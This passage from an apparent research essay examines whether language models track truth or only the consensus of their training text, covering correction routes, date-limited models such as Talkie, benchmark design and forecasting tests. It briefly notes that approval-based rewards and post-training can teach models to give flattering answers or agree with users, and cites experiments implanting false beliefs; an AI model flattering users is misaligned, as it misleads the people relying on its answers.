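- The system can register that the news conflicts with its answer.
- The news doesn't merely repeat the original mistake, as a second model trained on the same text might.
- The conflict is specific enough to show what needs changing.
- The answer changes in time, and for the better.

Reynolds uses "system" to mean the model together with any records, tools and people that can affect the answer. The same model can therefore correct itself in one setting but not in another. For example, it has a live route to correction if it runs the code it has written, reads the error message and rewrites the function, but not if it writes the function once and stops. When a user corrects a chatbot, the correction may last only for that conversation, because the model's parameters stay the same.

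In post-training, developers may reward a model for code that passes tests or for proofs that a checking program accepts. This provides a live route only during training, when the checker catches new errors and the model changes in response. Afterwards, the model keeps what it learned but no longer has the checker, so Reynolds counts this as an inherited constraint, though a stronger one. Rewards based on human approval are less reliable, because raters may prefer confident or flattering answers.

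A model that accepts a correction may not keep it. In the implanted-belief experiments described earlier, models often abandoned claims given only in the prompt when someone argued against them. Sutradhar and Roger trained models to accept claims stated in the prompt. This helped, but the models still abandoned the claims more easily than models that had learned them from documents. The claims in both studies were false, so true corrections might last longer.

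Measurements don't guarantee understanding either. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested language models on two engineering tasks, speeding up compiled programs and choosing the settings for a training run. In the task where the models could observe few of the causes, the rate of successful actions was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of correct explanations. In the other task, it was 30 points lower. The explanations were coherent in both. The sum of the two gaps is estimated imprecisely, with a 95% interval from 33 to 91 points, and two tasks can't establish a general pattern.

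### Can a system built for coherence track the truth?

Ackermann and Emanuilov take a stronger view than Reynolds. They argue that transformers model text and not the world, that nothing in the training objective allows transformers to track truth, and that no amount of data or reward can change this. They write that factual and fictional continuations are structurally indistinguishable inside a transformer.

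Both views predict that the model will name the wrong mayor in July. They differ over facts that people established before training ended. Reynolds accepts that a model can inherit a real constraint from the people who checked those facts, whereas Ackermann and Emanuilov think a correct answer shows only that the true statement was a common pattern.

The evidence counts against the stronger view. Reynolds cites Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello only from lists of moves. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers changed that representation, its predicted moves changed too. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar result for the map of Manhattan. Probes trained to separate true statements from false ones on one subject often work on other subjects, which should not happen if true and false statements were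 indistinguishable inside the model.

Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that the training objective does not refer to truth, but the mayor's old victory shows that an answer can still depend on the facts. Othello is an unusually favourable case because the list of moves fully determines the board, whereas text about the inn doesn't determine when it was built.

Reynolds proposes testing his account by giving a medical assistant some questions that can be answered from published guidelines and others that require a current measurement from the patient. His account predicts that access to records would help mainly with the guideline questions, and a measuring tool mainly with the questions about the patient. If access to records helped equally with both, that would count against his distinction between routes.

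He has not yet run this test on real systems. He also concedes that the same prediction follows from a simpler theory, that models do better when they get relevant information. To improve on that theory, his account would have to predict the results for new combinations of tools and tasks, with every classification fixed beforehand.

### Why the tests are hard to run

Researchers can change what they mean by a term after seeing the result. "Convergence" originally meant that models come to share a geometry, including distances. When some of the global scores did not hold up, Gröger and colleagues proposed that models share only neighbours. They may well be right, but a hypothesis that changes after each unfavourable result can never be refuted. Researchers can prevent this by choosing the measure, the layers and the null baseline in advance.

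The meaning of "coherent" is even easier to adjust after seeing the results. If a model learns a false law of gravity poorly but retains a myth, a defender of filtering can say that the law fitted badly with the rest of the text and the myth fitted well. To avoid this circularity, researchers need to score how well each falsehood fits before they train the model, perhaps by counting how many other statements in the corpus it contradicts.

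Answer keys can contain the same errors as the training data. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the key's answers to four of them are popular mistakes. A model that repeats the consensus scores 100, while a model that gets everything right scores 96. Using another language model as the grader doesn't solve this, because the two models' training text largely overlaps.

The choice of questions can make it harder to tell whether a model tracks the truth or only the consensus. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) turned events from Wikipedia into 2,148 questions and had a Google model answer them. They kept the 1,744 for which it gave Wikipedia's date and showed knowledge of the event, then used the same model as the grader. This was reasonable for finding out what older models had read, which was their purpose. In a test of truth-tracking, it would remove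 many of the questions on which the consensus might be wrong.

A finished assistant is a poor test of broad training, because post-training may have taught it to give the correct answer, or to agree with users when it would otherwise have disagreed.

Most developers of leading models also don't publish their training data. Without it, researchers can't tell how often a correct answer appears in the data, which they need to know to show that a model favors that answer more than its frequency would predict. They also can't check whether the test questions and answers were in the data. Even a model's stated cutoff date, when its training data should end, is not fully reliable. Luo and colleagues cite research showing that stated and effective cutoffs differ.

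### Five tests and what they predict

The table compares two hypotheses about broad training. The first is that broad training favours correct statements over errors. The second is that the model follows the balance of claims in its training texts, and any further tendency towards correct statements comes from post-training.

| Test | Prediction if broad training favours truth | Prediction if the model follows its texts | Results so far |
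|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a base model with the same model after post-training | The base model already gives correct answers more weight than their share of the text | The extra weight appears only after post-training | Base models do worse than chat models on common misconceptions, but the share of each answer in their data is unknown |
| Train on equal amounts of true text and text about a consistent false world | The true version gets more than half the probability | The two versions tie | Small models mostly showed a tie; a large model later trained on false documents accepted plausible claims more firmly than blatant ones |
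| Ask about matters on which most texts were wrong and experts later changed their minds | Minority views that proved right get more weight than equally rare views that proved wrong | Both get the same weight | Suitable models exist, but the main results concern other questions |
| Compare models with different cutoff dates | Models start to favour the correct view before most texts do | Models change when the texts change | Developers have mainly tested general ability and whether the cutoffs hold |
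| Forecast events that are not yet settled | Where a forecast departs from published opinion, it is usually closer to the outcome | Departures are no more accurate than published opinion | Researchers have measured how alike models' forecasting errors are, which doesn't test this |

Base and post-trained models are hard to compare because a base model only continues text and may fail to answer a question even when it has the information. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, includes one model in both forms. After post-training, the model's score on constrained writing tasks rose from 12.6 to 32.9, but its score on knowledge questions rose only from 20.3 to 22.6. Researchers should therefore compare the probabilities that the two versions give to the same answers, as well as what they write.

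Experiments with consistent false worlds have come closest to a direct test. Krestnikov's models mostly showed no preference, but his false worlds were small, and a large one is hard to write. Slocum and colleagues point out that a false law of gravity raises further questions, such as whether the length of the year changes. Their documents answer some of these questions, but no author can answer all of them. So a model might reject the false world because the documents have gaps, not because the real world is more coherent. Researchers could measure the effect of these gaps by also testing a true but unfamiliar subject, described in equally incomplete documents.

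### Models that stop at a date

A modern model has read how past disputes ended, so its correct answers about them may come from hindsight. Telling it to answer as if it were 1914 doesn't solve the problem. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found the results of such prompts unconvincing, partly because some answers explained what people in 1914 did not yet know. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) also reports that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge.

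Several groups have therefore trained models only on old text. The largest described here is Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford announced in *Introducing talkie* (2026). It learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on text from 1700 to 1913 and compared several such models on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

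| Model | Period of training text | Parameters | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.3 billion | 33.9% |
| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% |
| Talkie | up to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | up to 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

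Among the five models limited to old text, those with later cutoffs did better, but they were mostly larger too, so the table can't show how much the later text helped. Levine and colleagues made a better comparison by training a "modern twin" of Talkie on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. Talkie did worse on average, but removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar on language understanding and number skills. Errors in the scanned text may explain part of the remaining gap. In a separate experiment, training on uncorrected machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on human ones.

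Other projects cover more dates and languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents Polish models trained on text from before 1918. It also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Comparing models within such a family shows how an answer changes as the training text changes.

Continental drift would make a good test. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had moved, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. But by 1930, books already described the matching coastlines and fossils on either side of the Atlantic. Suppose that, of the passages in Talkie's corpus that take a side, 10% support Wegener. A model that matches frequencies would give his view a probability of about 0.1. A model that weighs how well his view fits the evidence might give it 0.2 or 0.3, so it could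 pass the test without agreeing with him.

One such result could be luck, since people remember Wegener because he turned out to be right. Researchers would need a list of minority views from the period, chosen by a fixed rule, including many that turned out to be wrong. If the model gave as much extra weight to the wrong views as to the right ones, it would only be favouring unusual opinions.

They would also need to leave out questions that nobody could have settled from the available text. In 1913, many astronomers thought the Andromeda nebula was part of the Milky Way. Edwin Hubble's measurements in the 1920s showed that it was far outside. A model with a 1913 cutoff might therefore place it inside the Milky Way, and one with a 1946 cutoff outside. This change would show that the later model inherited Hubble's correction, but it would provide little evidence about filtering, because the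 earlier model had no access to the measurements.

The published results don't yet include this kind of comparison. Levine and colleagues measured how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were according to Talkie. The improbability rose after the cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in their own and other date-limited models, but not in Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model. These results suggest that the cutoffs mostly work, but they don't show whether a model's picture of its own time was true. Unfamiliar names and vocabulary could also account for some of the improbability.

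Style can also distort the comparison between an old view and a newer one. *Chronologic* found that modern models sometimes did worse than guessing because they assigned higher probabilities to modern-sounding answers than to authentic period ones. A model trained on old text could likewise assign a low probability to a correct theory because its wording is too modern. To avoid this, both answers would have to be written in the style of the period.

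### Later knowledge in old text

A date-limited model is useful for these tests only if its training text stops at the cutoff. Some later text got into Talkie's training data, so the model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie's answers treat a second world war as unlikely. The model can therefore contain later information and still answer as if it had none, which makes leaks easy to miss.

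Later knowledge gets into old books in several ways. Librarians add stamps and catalogue notes, editors add introductions and footnotes, and some documents carry the wrong date. Levine and colleagues also found that AI systems that transcribe scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a model of classical Chinese, describes another project that used texts from before 1424, where 19% of the documents were later found to contain an eighteenth-century editorial layer. The model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* says that the standard GPT-1900 base model was trained on some text from after 1900. The developer used a cleaner base model for this version.

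Post-training can add modern influences to a model trained on old text. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge Talkie's answers, and after this training an earlier, smaller version wrote in lists like a modern website. Luo and colleagues instead took every answer in their post-training data from old documents and restricted its vocabulary to words in the source, plus a small set of common function words. Claude still wrote the questions for their first 1,000 examples, though people checked these for knowledge from after the period. The base model is therefore the safer choice for testing what broad training does.

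### Forecasts of unsettled events

Testing a model on events that haven't happened yet avoids leaks, because the outcomes can't be in its training data. The outcomes also show whether its predictions were right, so the grading doesn't depend on what most people believed.

A forecast can't satisfy Nozick's third condition in the usual way. If a frozen model correctly predicts that a bridge will open in May, it would have made the same prediction even if the work had later overrun. The same is true of the woman with the rubbish bag, and Sosa's objection explains why that need not matter. Forecasts can still show whether a model's picture of the world supports reliable expectations, even though its answers can't depend on the outcome.

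High accuracy alone wouldn't show that a model had improved on its sources, since it could be repeating good published forecasts. Suppose researchers ask 500 questions and record the model's probability and the average published estimate as of the model's cutoff date. On 80 of the questions, the two differ by more than 20 percentage points. If the model is closer to the outcome on 60 of those 80, it has probably extracted something that the published consensus missed. If it is closer on only 40, it did no better than the consensus where they disagreed.

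The 80 questions also have to be fairly independent. If 30 of them concern the same election, one surprising result could decide the comparison. Researchers would have to keep the model from using search tools, because a search could give it newer information than the published estimates were based on.

Date-limited models allow a quicker version of this test, because we already know what happened after a model's training text ends in, say, 1930. Levine and colleagues plan to measure how forecasts improve with model size and get worse over longer periods. Leaks are a problem here too, since a single footnote about the outcome in the training text could let a model recall what it appears to forecast.
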